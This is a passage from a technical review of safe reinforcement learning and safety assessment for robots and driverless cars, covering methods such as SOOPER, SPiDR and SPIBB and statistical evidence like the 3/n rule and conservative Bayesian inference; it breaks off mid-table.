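Safety here means staying in the region of attraction, the set of states from which the policy always brings the system back to its goal. To find such a region, engineers use a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. If $v$ decreases at every step from every state with $v(x)\le c$ except the goal, the system never leaves this set and converges to the goal. The energy of a mechanical system is often a suitable choice for $v$. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the value function from reinforcement learning, with costs in place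 of rewards.

Since the agent doesn't know the true dynamics, it checks the worst case in the band. The value of $v$ after the next step is at most

$$v(\mu(x,u))+L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u),$$

where $L_v$ is a Lipschitz constant of $v$. The agent checks this on a grid of states and requires an additional margin to cover the states between grid points. Suppose $v(x)=1$, the model predicts that the next value will be 0.7, $L_v=1$, $\beta=2$ and the margin is 0.05. If $\sigma=0.1$, the upper bound is 0.9, which is below 0.95, so the state passes. If $\sigma=0.2$, the upper bound is 1.1 and the state fails, although the prediction is the same.

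The algorithm looks for a policy and the largest $c$ for which every grid state in the region passes. It then picks the most uncertain state-action pair in the region whose next state is certain to stay inside, and uses the current policy to return. Each measurement narrows the band, so more states pass and the region grows. By the theorem, the system has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of never leaving the true region of attraction. After finitely many measurements, the agent has also certified everything that an ideal learner could certify if it started from the same region and knew the result of each safe step to within $\varepsilon$.

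In simulation, the method learned to balance an inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The prior model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown substantially and lay within the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen. But the researchers considered the theoretical $\beta$ too conservative and set it to 2, which gives a high probability of safety for each state separately instead of for all states together. Fiedler and colleagues used the same value in SafeOpt and saw unsafe measurements in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one test function.

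The grid also limits the method to small systems. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum described by an angle and a speed needs 10,000 grid points, but a drone described by 12 numbers needs $10^{24}$. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) avoids the grid by checking only the current state. At each step, its controller looks for inputs that would make a Lyapunov function fall fast enough even if the model erred by $\beta\sigma$ in the worst direction, and picks the one closest to the input of a simple linear controller. If no such input exists, the controller may break this condition at a penalty, so it always has an input to apply, but that input may be unsafe.

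### Planning against sampled models

A policy for a longer task has to be safe over a whole sequence of steps. The natural requirement is that its expected cost stays within a limit $d$ for every dynamics function in the band,

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F_n}J_c(\pi,f)\le d,$$

where $J_c$ is the expected total cost of an episode and $\mathcal F_n$ is the set of all functions within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the posterior mean after $n$ episodes. This maximum is generally intractable. The band is also pessimistic in the same way as a rectangular uncertainty set, because it allows the error to jump from one extreme to the other between neighbouring states, which a function with a small norm cannot do.

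*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the band with a finite number of random functions. The method requires two main pieces of prior knowledge. The first is a prior model, from a simulator or existing data, whose error in each state variable has an RKHS norm of at most a known $B$. The second is that at least one policy keeps the expected cost below $d$ by some margin $\Delta$ for every function in the initial band.

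The initial band has a half-width of $B\sqrt{k(z,z)}$ at each state-action pair $z$. With $B=2$ and a kernel variance of 1, the prediction for each state variable could be off by as much as 2, and probably no policy could be certified as safe. With a kernel variance of 0.0001, it could be off by at most 0.02. The prior model must therefore be good enough to certify a policy before learning begins.

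The algorithm draws $M$ functions from the Gaussian-process prior at the start. In each episode, it does the following:

1. It clips every sampled function to the current band, so that none contradicts what the agent has learned.
2. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward under the posterior mean, subject to two constraints. The expected cost must be at most $d-\Delta_\zeta$ under every sampled function, where $\Delta_\zeta$ is a safety margin, and the total uncertainty $\sigma_n$ along the predicted path must reach a set minimum.
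3. It runs this policy for an episode and updates the Gaussian process.

When no safe policy is informative enough to meet the minimum, there is little left to learn safely, so the algorithm drops the second constraint and returns the policy with the highest predicted reward. Earlier methods usually added a bonus for uncertainty to the reward, and that bonus needs careful tuning. This algorithm gives up no reward to explore when the most rewarding policy is already informative enough.

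The safety proof depends on at least one sampled function being within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. For this to hold with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough that

$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\left(1-\exp\left(-d_x\left(\tfrac12B^2+\phi(\zeta)\right)\right)\right)}.$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables, and $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function from a zero-mean Gaussian process stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. The margin $\Delta_\zeta$ covers the remaining difference between that sample and the true dynamics. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode. Under further conditions on the kernel, the algorithm also stops after finitely many episodes. The final policy is then close to the best one reachable from the initial safe policies along a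 continuous path of safe policies.

The guarantee covers a policy's average cost, so single episodes may exceed the limit. It can also require a very large number of samples. The formula gives about 1.3 million for two state variables, $B=2$, $\delta=0.1$ and a 1% probability of staying within $\zeta$. Even 1% is optimistic, because the margin grows with the square of the episode's length, which forces $\zeta$ to be very small. For an episode of 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, process noise of 0.1 and $\Delta=5$, $\zeta$ must be below 0.000035.

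Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their experiments with Gaussian processes. One task was to swing up a pendulum while limiting its speed, and the other was to swing up a pole on a cart while limiting how far the cart moved. For the cart, they supplied an initial dataset to allow a safe start. In five runs of each task, their method met the safety constraint in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the posterior mean violated it on both tasks, which is good evidence that accounting for uncertainty matters.

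The main experiments are weaker evidence for the theorem because they used far fewer samples and drew a new random error at every step instead of keeping each sampled function fixed, a shortcut the theory does not cover. In a separate comparison, the version the theory covers also had no violations and earned similar rewards.

### When neural networks replace Gaussian processes

The computing time of exact Gaussian-process regression grows with the cube of the number of observations, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) reduces this time with an approximation that has its own error bounds, so a controller can seek out uncertain regions without losing its safety guarantee. For systems with many variables, researchers more often train a group of neural networks, called an ensemble,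 to predict the next state and use the disagreement between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

Vignola and colleagues also tested their method with an ensemble of five networks, each replacing a sampled function. The policy must meet the cost limit according to every network, and the disagreement between the networks replaces $\sigma$ in the exploration constraint. But an ensemble has no known norm bound and no $\beta$, and there is no guarantee that any of the networks is close to the truth. If all five make the same error, their disagreement stays small and the agent does not become more cautious. The researchers describe this version as a heuristic that their theorems do not cover.

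They tried it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle made of tyres. Because the controls and sensors had delays, the model also needed past measurements, for a total of 45 input numbers. In place of the formal assumptions about the prior, they trained the ensemble on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, with a limit that allowed light contact. In three runs of 75 episodes each, the car improved on the original policy and its average cost stayed within the limit. Using only the average of the networks' cost estimates led to higher costs.

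In 25 runs on each of five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, the ensemble version stayed within the safety limits throughout training. It also earned more reward than SOOPER, a recent method that falls back on an existing policy for safety. A similar learner without any caution exceeded the limits on some tasks. On the cart and pole, five networks were enough for safety, and larger ensembles stayed further from the limit but earned slightly less reward.

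## What can simulators and existing policies contribute?

The method of Vignola and colleagues needs a prior model of the dynamics and at least one safe policy to start. Engineers often have both already. A simulator contains much of what they know about the dynamics, and a working controller contains knowledge about how to behave. An agent can crash in a simulator thousands of times without damaging anything, but a policy it learns there may fail on the real machine. An existing controller may be safe but far from optimal.

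### Why safety on average is not enough

Domain randomisation is the usual way to prepare a policy for the difference between a simulator and reality. Because the engineers do not know the exact friction, mass or motor strength, they train the policy in many versions of the simulator, with parameters $\xi$ drawn from a distribution $\mu$. This distribution acts as a prior over the real parameters. With a safety constraint, the problem becomes

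$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\left[C_\xi(\pi)\right]\le d,$$

where $J_\xi$ and $C_\xi$ are the expected discounted reward and cost in the simulator with parameters $\xi$, and $d$ is the limit.

The constraint limits only the average cost over $\mu$. Suppose a robot's policy has a cost of 2 on a floor with good grip and 14 on a slippery one, the two floors are equally likely under $\mu$, and the limit is 10. The average is 8, so the policy satisfies the constraint. If the real floor is slippery, the policy exceeds the limit by 4, even though the simulator modelled that floor perfectly.

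The real environment may also differ from every simulated one. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, give an example in which an arbitrarily small difference is enough to cause a violation. From a start state, the agent moves either to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state that gives neither. In all the simulators, action 1 leads to the costly state with probability $0.5+\varepsilon$ and action 2 with probability 0.5. In reality, both probabilities are higher by $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a limit of 4.95, the costs are:

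| | Cost in simulation | Real cost | Simulated cost plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 4.95 | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| Action 2 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 4.95 |

Action 1 earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation, so domain randomisation picks it for any distribution $\mu$. But only action 2 is safe in reality. The last column shows the correction that As and colleagues propose.

### Adding the simulator's error to the cost

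Their correction starts from a bound on how much the simulators can understate the real cost. At each step, a simulator may send the agent to slightly wrong places. The Wasserstein distance $D_W$ measures how far it misplaces the probability. If the expected future cost changes by at most $L_C$ per unit of distance between states, the misplacement changes the expected future cost by at most $L_C D_W$. Adding this up over all steps gives

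$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[C_\xi(\pi)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}L_C\,D_W(p_\xi,p^\star)(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $p_\xi$ and $p^\star$ are the simulated and real dynamics. The sum covers the states that the policy visits in simulation, so a simulator can be badly wrong in places the policy avoids without affecting the bound.

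The agent can therefore train as usual but add a penalty of $\gamma L_C D_W$ to the cost of every step, using the largest $D_W$ over all the simulators. In the example, $L_C$ is 10 and $D_W$ is 0.05 at the start state, so the penalty is 0.45. This rules out action 1 and leaves action 2 exactly at the limit. (The penalty formula in the paper also divides by $1-\gamma$, which the proof does not need. At $\gamma=0.9$, the penalty becomes ten times as large and would rule out both actions here.)

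Computing $D_W$ requires knowing the real dynamics. SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead. It asks $n$ randomly chosen simulators to predict the next state and adds up the variances of the predictions over the state's components:

$$v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\operatorname{Var}\left(s'_{1,j},\ldots,s'_{n,j}\right).$$

The penalty is then $\lambda v(s,a)$ for some weight $\lambda$. As et al. prove that, with high probability, the largest $D_W$ is at most a constant times $v$, plus terms that shrink as $n$ grows and a term proportional to $\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the KL divergence of the real dynamics from the mixture of all the simulators. The theorem also requires the predictions to have some minimum spread.

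The $\varepsilon$ term is the weak point because adding simulators does not reduce it. Like the networks in an ensemble, the simulators can all share the same error. The theorem also gives no bound if something possible in reality is impossible in every simulator, because the KL divergence is then infinite. SPiDR's guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that the simulators' disagreement reflects their common error.

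In the experiments, the penalty worked even where this assumption was doubtful. In one test, the researchers trained the agent on a simple car model that ignored the forces between tyres and ground, and tested it on a model that included them. Of four methods, only SPiDR stayed within the cost limit. Its penalty may have helped by discouraging fast driving in general. On all six simulated tasks, SPiDR met the constraint and ordinary domain randomisation violated it. Eight simulators were enough for safety in the three tasks where the researchers varied $n$.

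### From simulation to real robots

As and colleagues then tested the policies on a remote-controlled race car (five trials per policy) and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot (ten trials per policy). The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and it incurred a cost of 1 at every step on which any joint came too close to the end of its range. Both SPiDR and ordinary domain randomisation met the limits in simulation, but only SPiDR met them on the real robots.

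SPiDR improved safety with little loss of performance. On the car, it earned more reward than domain randomisation, because the latter's policies drove too fast and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward in the move from simulation to reality, and SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. However, it had trained in a single simulator without randomisation, so this comparison is weak evidence about how well it handles uncertainty.

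Simpler remedies did not work as well as SPiDR. In simulation, domain randomisation still produced unsafe policies after the researchers widened the range of the car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. For the real car, training with a stricter cost limit lowered the real cost, but not by enough. Even with a limit of zero, the car remained unsafe, partly because the training algorithm could not find a policy that met that limit. A stricter limit also adds the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR adds more where the simulators' predictions differ.

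The results depend on $\lambda$. The researchers recommend starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the cost, then lowering it on the real robot until the measured cost approaches the limit. If the starting value is large enough, the first real trial is safe without any real data. But choosing that value requires judging how good the simulator is, and the later adjustments rely on real measurements, which the method was meant to avoid.

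### Widening the range until real data look familiar

A designer who has some recordings from the real environment can use them to decide how much to randomise. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, propose a method called UARL that does this without ever running the new policy on the real system. It needs a small set of recordings made with an existing policy, and works as follows:

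1. Collect data in a simulator with a narrow range of parameters, and again with a somewhat wider range.
2. Train a policy and a group of critics, neural networks that predict the return of each action. The training objective favours accurate predictions on the narrow range and penalises them on the data from the wider range, so that the critics disagree in unfamiliar conditions.
3. Measure how much the critics disagree on the real recordings.
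4. If they disagree by more than a threshold, treat the wider range as familiar, widen it again and continue training. Otherwise, deploy the policy.

The researchers tested this on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, with ten recordings from a safe default policy. At first, the simulator varied the mass of the robot's body by ±1 kg. The critics disagreed too much on the real recordings, so the test blocked deployment. After further training with variations of up to ±3 kg, still narrower than the simulator's default of ±5 kg, all the recordings passed. The method widened the range of ground friction in the same way. The policy then walked on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo for 60 seconds at a time, carrying a 3 kg load, without a failure.

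Passing the test does not certify that a policy is safe. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that low disagreement is "necessary but not sufficient" for the real environment to lie within the simulated range, because the critics may agree by coincidence. Their own error formula shows how this can happen. If $Q_i$ are the critics' predictions, $\mu$ their mean and $Q^\star$ the true value, then

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left(Q_i-Q^\star\right)^2=\sigma^2+\left(\mu-Q^\star\right)^2.$$

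The test measures only the variance $\sigma^2$. If all the critics predict 10 and the true value is 2, the variance is zero but the squared error is 64.

They also claim to prove that any change in the physical parameters changes the true values by at least a proportional amount, which would make the parameter change detectable. The proof is invalid because it treats an upper limit on the change in values as a lower limit. The claim is also false in general, since a change in friction doesn't affect a robot that stands still.

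Even perfect critics would leave other gaps. The recordings come from the old policy, so they may not include the situations the new policy will lead the robot into. Setting the threshold from data within the simulated range limits how often the test rejects a familiar environment, but not how often it accepts a dangerous one. The critics predict the return, which may hardly change when a rare accident becomes more likely.

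The evidence that the test predicts performance comes mainly from simulation. For a simulated four-legged robot with varying mass, lower disagreement correlated with higher returns. But both changed over three rounds of training, so the correlation may partly reflect the policy's general improvement. The trials on ANYmal-D show that the approved policy worked, but they don't show that the blocked one would have failed. The test is more useful for blocking a policy than for approving one.

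### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

An existing policy can serve as a baseline to improve on. *Safe policy improvement* uses a fixed dataset to find a new policy that is very unlikely to be much worse than the baseline. It doesn't require the baseline to be good or the new policy to meet a separate safety constraint, so if the baseline is dangerous, the new policy can be just as dangerous.

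*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) does this with a rule known as SPIBB. The designer chooses a threshold $N$. For every state-action pair that appears fewer than $N$ times in the data, the new policy must take the action with the same probability as the baseline. In each state, the new policy gives all the remaining probability to whichever other action looks best under the nominal model.

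Suppose the baseline takes four actions in some state with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the data contain 40, 30, 4 and 2 examples of them. With a threshold of 10 examples, the new policy keeps the baseline's probabilities for the last two actions and gives the remaining 0.7 to whichever of the first two looks better. Even if the fourth action did extremely well in its two tries, the new policy cannot choose it more often than the baseline does.

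SPIBB optimises for the nominal model but departs from the baseline policy only where it has enough data to judge the change. A robust MDP instead plans for the worst model in an uncertainty set, which can make the agent avoid anything unfamiliar. In a small grid world, Laroche and colleagues found that the robust policies stayed in the middle, where data were most plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. SPIBB could still head for the goal because the baseline did.

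### What the guarantee requires

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy $\pi$ is at most $\zeta$ worse than the baseline $\pi_b$ in the true environment, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}}-\left[\rho(\pi,\bar P)-\rho(\pi_b,\bar P)\right].$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and the bracketed term is the predicted improvement under the nominal model $\bar P$. Earlier guarantees depended on the rarest state-action pair in the data, so one action that the baseline never tried made them useless. This guarantee depends instead on $N$, which the designer sets, and rare pairs only limit how much the policy can improve.

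The constants are still very large. The grid world has 25 states, four actions, a maximum return of 1 and $\gamma=0.95$. With $\delta=0.1$ and a threshold of 20, the first term of $\zeta$ is about 126, even though the returns of two policies can differ by at most 1. Reducing this term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 32 million. Knowing that each action can lead to only four next states would replace $2^{25}$ with $2^4$, but the threshold would still be about 13 million, because its size comes mostly from the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

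In the experiments, Laroche and colleagues used thresholds of around 5 to 20, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. They generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and measured the average return in the worst 1% of runs. In the grid world, the baseline had a return of 0.4 and the best policy had a return of 0.6. Solving the nominal model without restrictions improved on the baseline on average, but it sometimes produced disastrous policies, even with large datasets. This happened because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst runs, except with a low threshold and only ten recorded trajectories.

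A looser version lets the agent lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it. In the example above, it could drop the last two actions and give all the probability to one of the first two. This version has no proven guarantee of improvement, yet it was safer and better in most of the tests. This seems to be because a reasonable baseline mostly avoids bad actions, so an action that is rare in its data is more likely to be bad. When the data came from a random policy instead, the original version did slightly better.

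Both versions need the baseline's action probabilities as well as its data. A designer who has only the data can estimate these probabilities from the observed action frequencies, but the estimates are least reliable in rarely visited states, where the rule depends on them most.

For larger problems, the researchers replaced exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contain and estimated the values with a neural network. On a simulated helicopter task, an unrestricted network did much worse than the baseline. With a threshold of at least 8, SPIBB beat the baseline even in the worst 10% of runs. Like Plaut and colleagues' algorithm for asking a mentor, this version needs a distance measure that reflects which situations are really alike.

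### Exploring with a safe policy in reserve

SPIBB never collects new data, so it can't learn about actions that the baseline avoids. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing policy to make exploration safe. Its method, SOOPER, lets the agent try a new policy and switches back to the existing one before the expected cost can exceed the limit. The existing policy, called the policy prior, may come from a simulator or recorded data. It must meet the cost limit under every model of the dynamics that the agent initially considers possible.

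Before each action, the agent adds up the cost it has already incurred and a cautious estimate of the cost still to come:

$$\Phi_t=\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau)+\gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t).$$

$Q_n$ is the expected cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy for the rest of the episode. The agent computes $Q_n$ with its current nominal model and adds a penalty of $\lambda\|\sigma_n\|$ at every step, where $\sigma_n$ is the model's uncertainty. If $\Phi_t$ is below the limit $d$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it follows the prior policy until the episode ends.

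Suppose the limit is 10, the agent has used 4, and $\gamma^t=0.8$. An action with $Q_n=6$ gives a total of 8.8, so the agent takes it. An action with $Q_n=8$ gives 10.4, so the agent switches. The agent can take actions that the prior policy would never choose, as long as the prior policy could still finish the episode within the limit.

The safety proof applies the same reasoning at each step. The agent can rely on the prior policy at the start because that policy meets the limit by assumption. After any action that passes the test, the agent can still switch to the prior policy and keep the expected total cost below $d$. So, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, provided that the true dynamics always lie within the model's error band. As with Vignola and colleagues' guarantee, the actual cost of a single episode may still exceed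 the limit.

The proof requires a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics and a large weight $\lambda$ on the uncertainty penalty. For four state variables, $\gamma=0.9$, noise of 0.1, $\beta=2$, a kernel of at most 1 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the formula gives $\lambda=540$. An uncertainty of only 0.01 adds 5.4 to the cost of a step. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues tune $\lambda$ and use an ensemble of neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

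### Learning to need the old policy less

A safe fallback alone would not make the agent improve, so SOOPER trains a new policy in its learned model. Each training episode ends as soon as the safety test would trigger a switch to the prior policy, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a switch whenever it can safely earn more by itself. In an experiment without this feature, the agent kept triggering switches and did not reach the best safe performance.

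The agent also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states. The resulting data narrow the error band, which lowers $Q_n$ and allows actions that previously failed the test. Many earlier methods first explored without regard to reward until they had enlarged the set of safe policies, and only then looked for a good one. SOOPER does both at once, so Wendl and colleagues can bound the reward it loses during learning as well as at the end. Over $N$ episodes, the total regret grows no faster than

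$$\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt N,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the maximum information gain. This is sublinear for a squared exponential kernel, but only in the very long run. With three state and action variables in total, 1,000 episodes and constants set to 1, the usual bound on $\Gamma$ makes the first factor alone about $10^{13}$.

The experiments give a better idea of how fast SOOPER learns. On five simulated tasks, the researchers used SPiDR to train prior policies under the wrong dynamics, then continued training with SOOPER under the right ones. SOOPER met the constraint throughout training on every task and did at least as well as any other method that met it. It remained safe when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, although the prior policies had been trained without these errors. It also worked when the agent saw only camera images,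 and when the prior policy was trained on two million recorded steps instead of in a simulator.

Another test separated two uses of the prior policy, as a starting point for learning and as a fallback. The goal was half as wide as the one the prior policy had trained on. An agent that started from the prior policy and used an emergency brake as its fallback was safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Agents that learned from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, even with the prior policy as a fallback, so much of the benefit came from starting with the prior policy.

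Finally, the researchers trained SOOPER directly on a real race car, which had to steer around three obstacles made of tyres. In five runs with a prior policy from a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward and kept the average cost within the limit throughout. The researchers then drove the car with the simulator-trained policy, recorded 25,000 steps, and used only these recordings to train a new, cautious prior policy. SOOPER improved on this policy too, while still meeting the constraint. The simulator contributed indirectly to this second experiment, because its policy made the recordings safe to collect.

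## What can a record of safe operation prove?

The methods described so far judge a policy mainly through a model of its environment. A developer can also run the policy and count its failures. For example, the four-legged robot that As and colleagues trained with SPiDR completed ten trials without a fall. A policy that fell in 26% of trials would have a 5% chance of completing ten without a fall, so this record rules out only fall rates above 26%, at 95% confidence. A longer record without failures rules out lower rates, but the record has to be extremely long for accidents as rare as fatal car crashes.

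### The 3/n rule

Suppose each trial fails with the same small probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn=\ln 20\approx 3.0$. After $n$ failure-free trials, the developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence, in the frequentist sense, that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. If one of the $n$ trials fails, this bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and if three fail, it rises to about $7.8/n$.

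In 2013, the United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a driverless car does no worse, its developer needs $3.0/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or 275 million, miles without a death. Strigini (2021) translates this into 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 miles per hour. It takes even longer to demonstrate a modest improvement. If a fleet's observed death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would need about 5 billion miles, with some 43 deaths, to show with 95% confidence that it was better at all. (These figures come from a RAND Corporation study that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use for comparison.)

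A driverless fleet has only recently come close to the first of these distances. Waymo, which runs a taxi service in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The total through March was about 220 million, according to Waymo (2026), so the fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter. By the company's analysis, its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving a death or serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published percentages imply three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. With three crashes, the upper limit on the rate is 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

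This is strong evidence about serious crashes but much weaker evidence about deaths, which the summary figures do not count separately. The upper limit would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human figure, even if none of the three crashes was fatal, and 2.9 if all three were. The national figure is also a poor match because it covers all kinds of roads, while Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped, as Quartz (2026) points out. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

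Waymo collected this evidence after deciding to remove the driver, so a regulator who has to decide before the driver is removed needs another source of confidence.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

Before a car drives on public roads, its developers will have tested it in simulation and may have verified a simple backup system that can stop it. An assessor who expresses this evidence as a complete prior distribution, like the Dirichlet priors for transition models, has to choose one exact distribution. The evidence rarely justifies one over another, and when the data contain no failures, the choice can determine the result.

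Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires much less from the assessor, who states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. CBI then computes the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

Zhao and colleagues use two such beliefs about the unknown death rate per mile, $X$. The first is that $X$ meets an engineering target $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$. The second is that $X$ can't be below some tiny floor, because even a perfect driver can have a tyre burst. After $n$ miles without a death, the assessor must work out how confident to be that $X$ is at most $p$, a looser limit than $\varepsilon$.

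The worst prior puts all its probability on two values. The share $\theta$ has to lie at or below $\varepsilon$. Placing it exactly at $\varepsilon$ makes the clean record as unlikely as possible for a safe car, so the record gives the least support to the claim. The remaining $1-\theta$ does the most damage just above $p$, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as it can be. By Bayes' rule, the assessor's confidence is then at least

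$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

For 95% confidence, this requires about

$$n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

miles. Let $p$ be the human death rate and $\varepsilon$ a hundredth of it:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed to show it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
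| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| No prior (3/n rule) | 275 million |

With a strong prior, the assessor needs only a quarter of the miles, but a weak prior increases the requirement. If the prior confidence were 95%, the formula would require no driving. The saving is therefore only as trustworthy as the prior, and it is bold to be 90% confident that a new car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Road testing can't confirm that belief, because the theorem gives no confidence in any limit stricter than $\varepsilon$, however long the clean record.

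With 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the mileage that the same theorem requires from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The worst prior now puts all the probability that the car is safe on the lowest death rate allowed, which Zhao and colleagues set at $10^{-15}$ per mile. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so under this prior the death is strong evidence that the car is not safe.

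The worst-case prior also depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit does not give the highest expected death rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question can give an optimistic answer.

### Expanding a fleet in stages

Early in a deployment, the practical question is often whether a small fleet will get through the next few months without an accident. This is much easier to answer than whether its death rate is below one in 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses the short-term question to plan a gradual expansion, which it calls confidence bootstrapping. A small fleet operates first. If it has no accidents, that record justifies a further period of operation, and the record from that period justifies the next.

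In the simplest version, the assessor states only the probability $P$ that the system has no dangerous fault and so will never cause an accident. If it does have a fault, its failure rate could be anything. Let $u$ be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past record without an accident. The chance of an accident during the next period, which is $k$ times as long as the record, is then at most

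$$\max_{0\le u\le 1}\ \frac{(1-P)\left(u-u^{1+k}\right)}{P+(1-P)\,u}.$$

A system with a severe fault would probably have failed already, and one with a very slight fault will probably not fail soon, so the worst case lies in between. With $P=0.92$ and $k=5$, the worst case is a system that had a 69% chance of producing the clean record, and the chance of an accident is 4.8%. The assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the fleet will complete another five times its past operation without an accident. Bishop and colleagues call this limit the confidence horizon.

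| Future operation, as a multiple of the record | Prior confidence needed for 95% confidence of no accident |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

Short steps require only moderate prior confidence. To look far ahead, the assessor must already be almost as confident as the final claim requires.

A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. Suppose five driverless trucks work in a mine for 24 months without an accident. The record is 120 vehicle-months, so with $k=5$ the horizon is 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for the same five trucks. If the operator then adds ten trucks a month, the fleet will reach that horizon in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months. The operator can therefore choose a growth rate that leaves enough time to react.

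The method suits simple systems in closed environments, where an assessor might reasonably believe that there is no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to believe this of a passenger car that relies on machine learning, so for such cars they offer an approximation that covers only a short test phase. If an assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres and accepts a 10% risk of an accident, then $k=3$, and the test fleet can grow from one car in the first month to three in the second and nine in the third. The approximation holds for about 100 vehicle-months, after which even an accident rate that low adds noticeably to the risk.

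One objection is that the first stage has no record behind it, so its safety depends entirely on the prior. If $P$ is 0.92, there is an 8% chance that the system has a dangerous fault, and the people around it bear that risk while the record accumulates. If the prior is right, though, the total chance of an accident never exceeds 8%, however long the fleet operates. A clean pilot phase is a poor safeguard against an overly optimistic prior, since a faulty system may well get through it.

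### When the log omits the type of failure

These calculations treat all failures alike, but a system can fail in different ways. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre a car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can miss a hazard or raise a false alarm, but a log may record only that it made an error. Salako and Muhammad show that CBI's result can be far too optimistic when this detail is missing, even though CBI always takes the worst prior.

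In their scenario, the assessor is 90% confident that the two error rates total at most $1.09\times10^{-10}$ per decision. The monitor makes a long series of correct decisions, which gives the assessor 95% confidence in some limit on the total error rate. The monitor then makes one error. The question is how many more correct decisions will restore 95% confidence in that limit.

| What the assessor knows | First error after 69 million decisions | First error after 900 billion decisions |
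|---|---|---|
| Only that an error occurred | 1.4 billion more | about 9 billion more |
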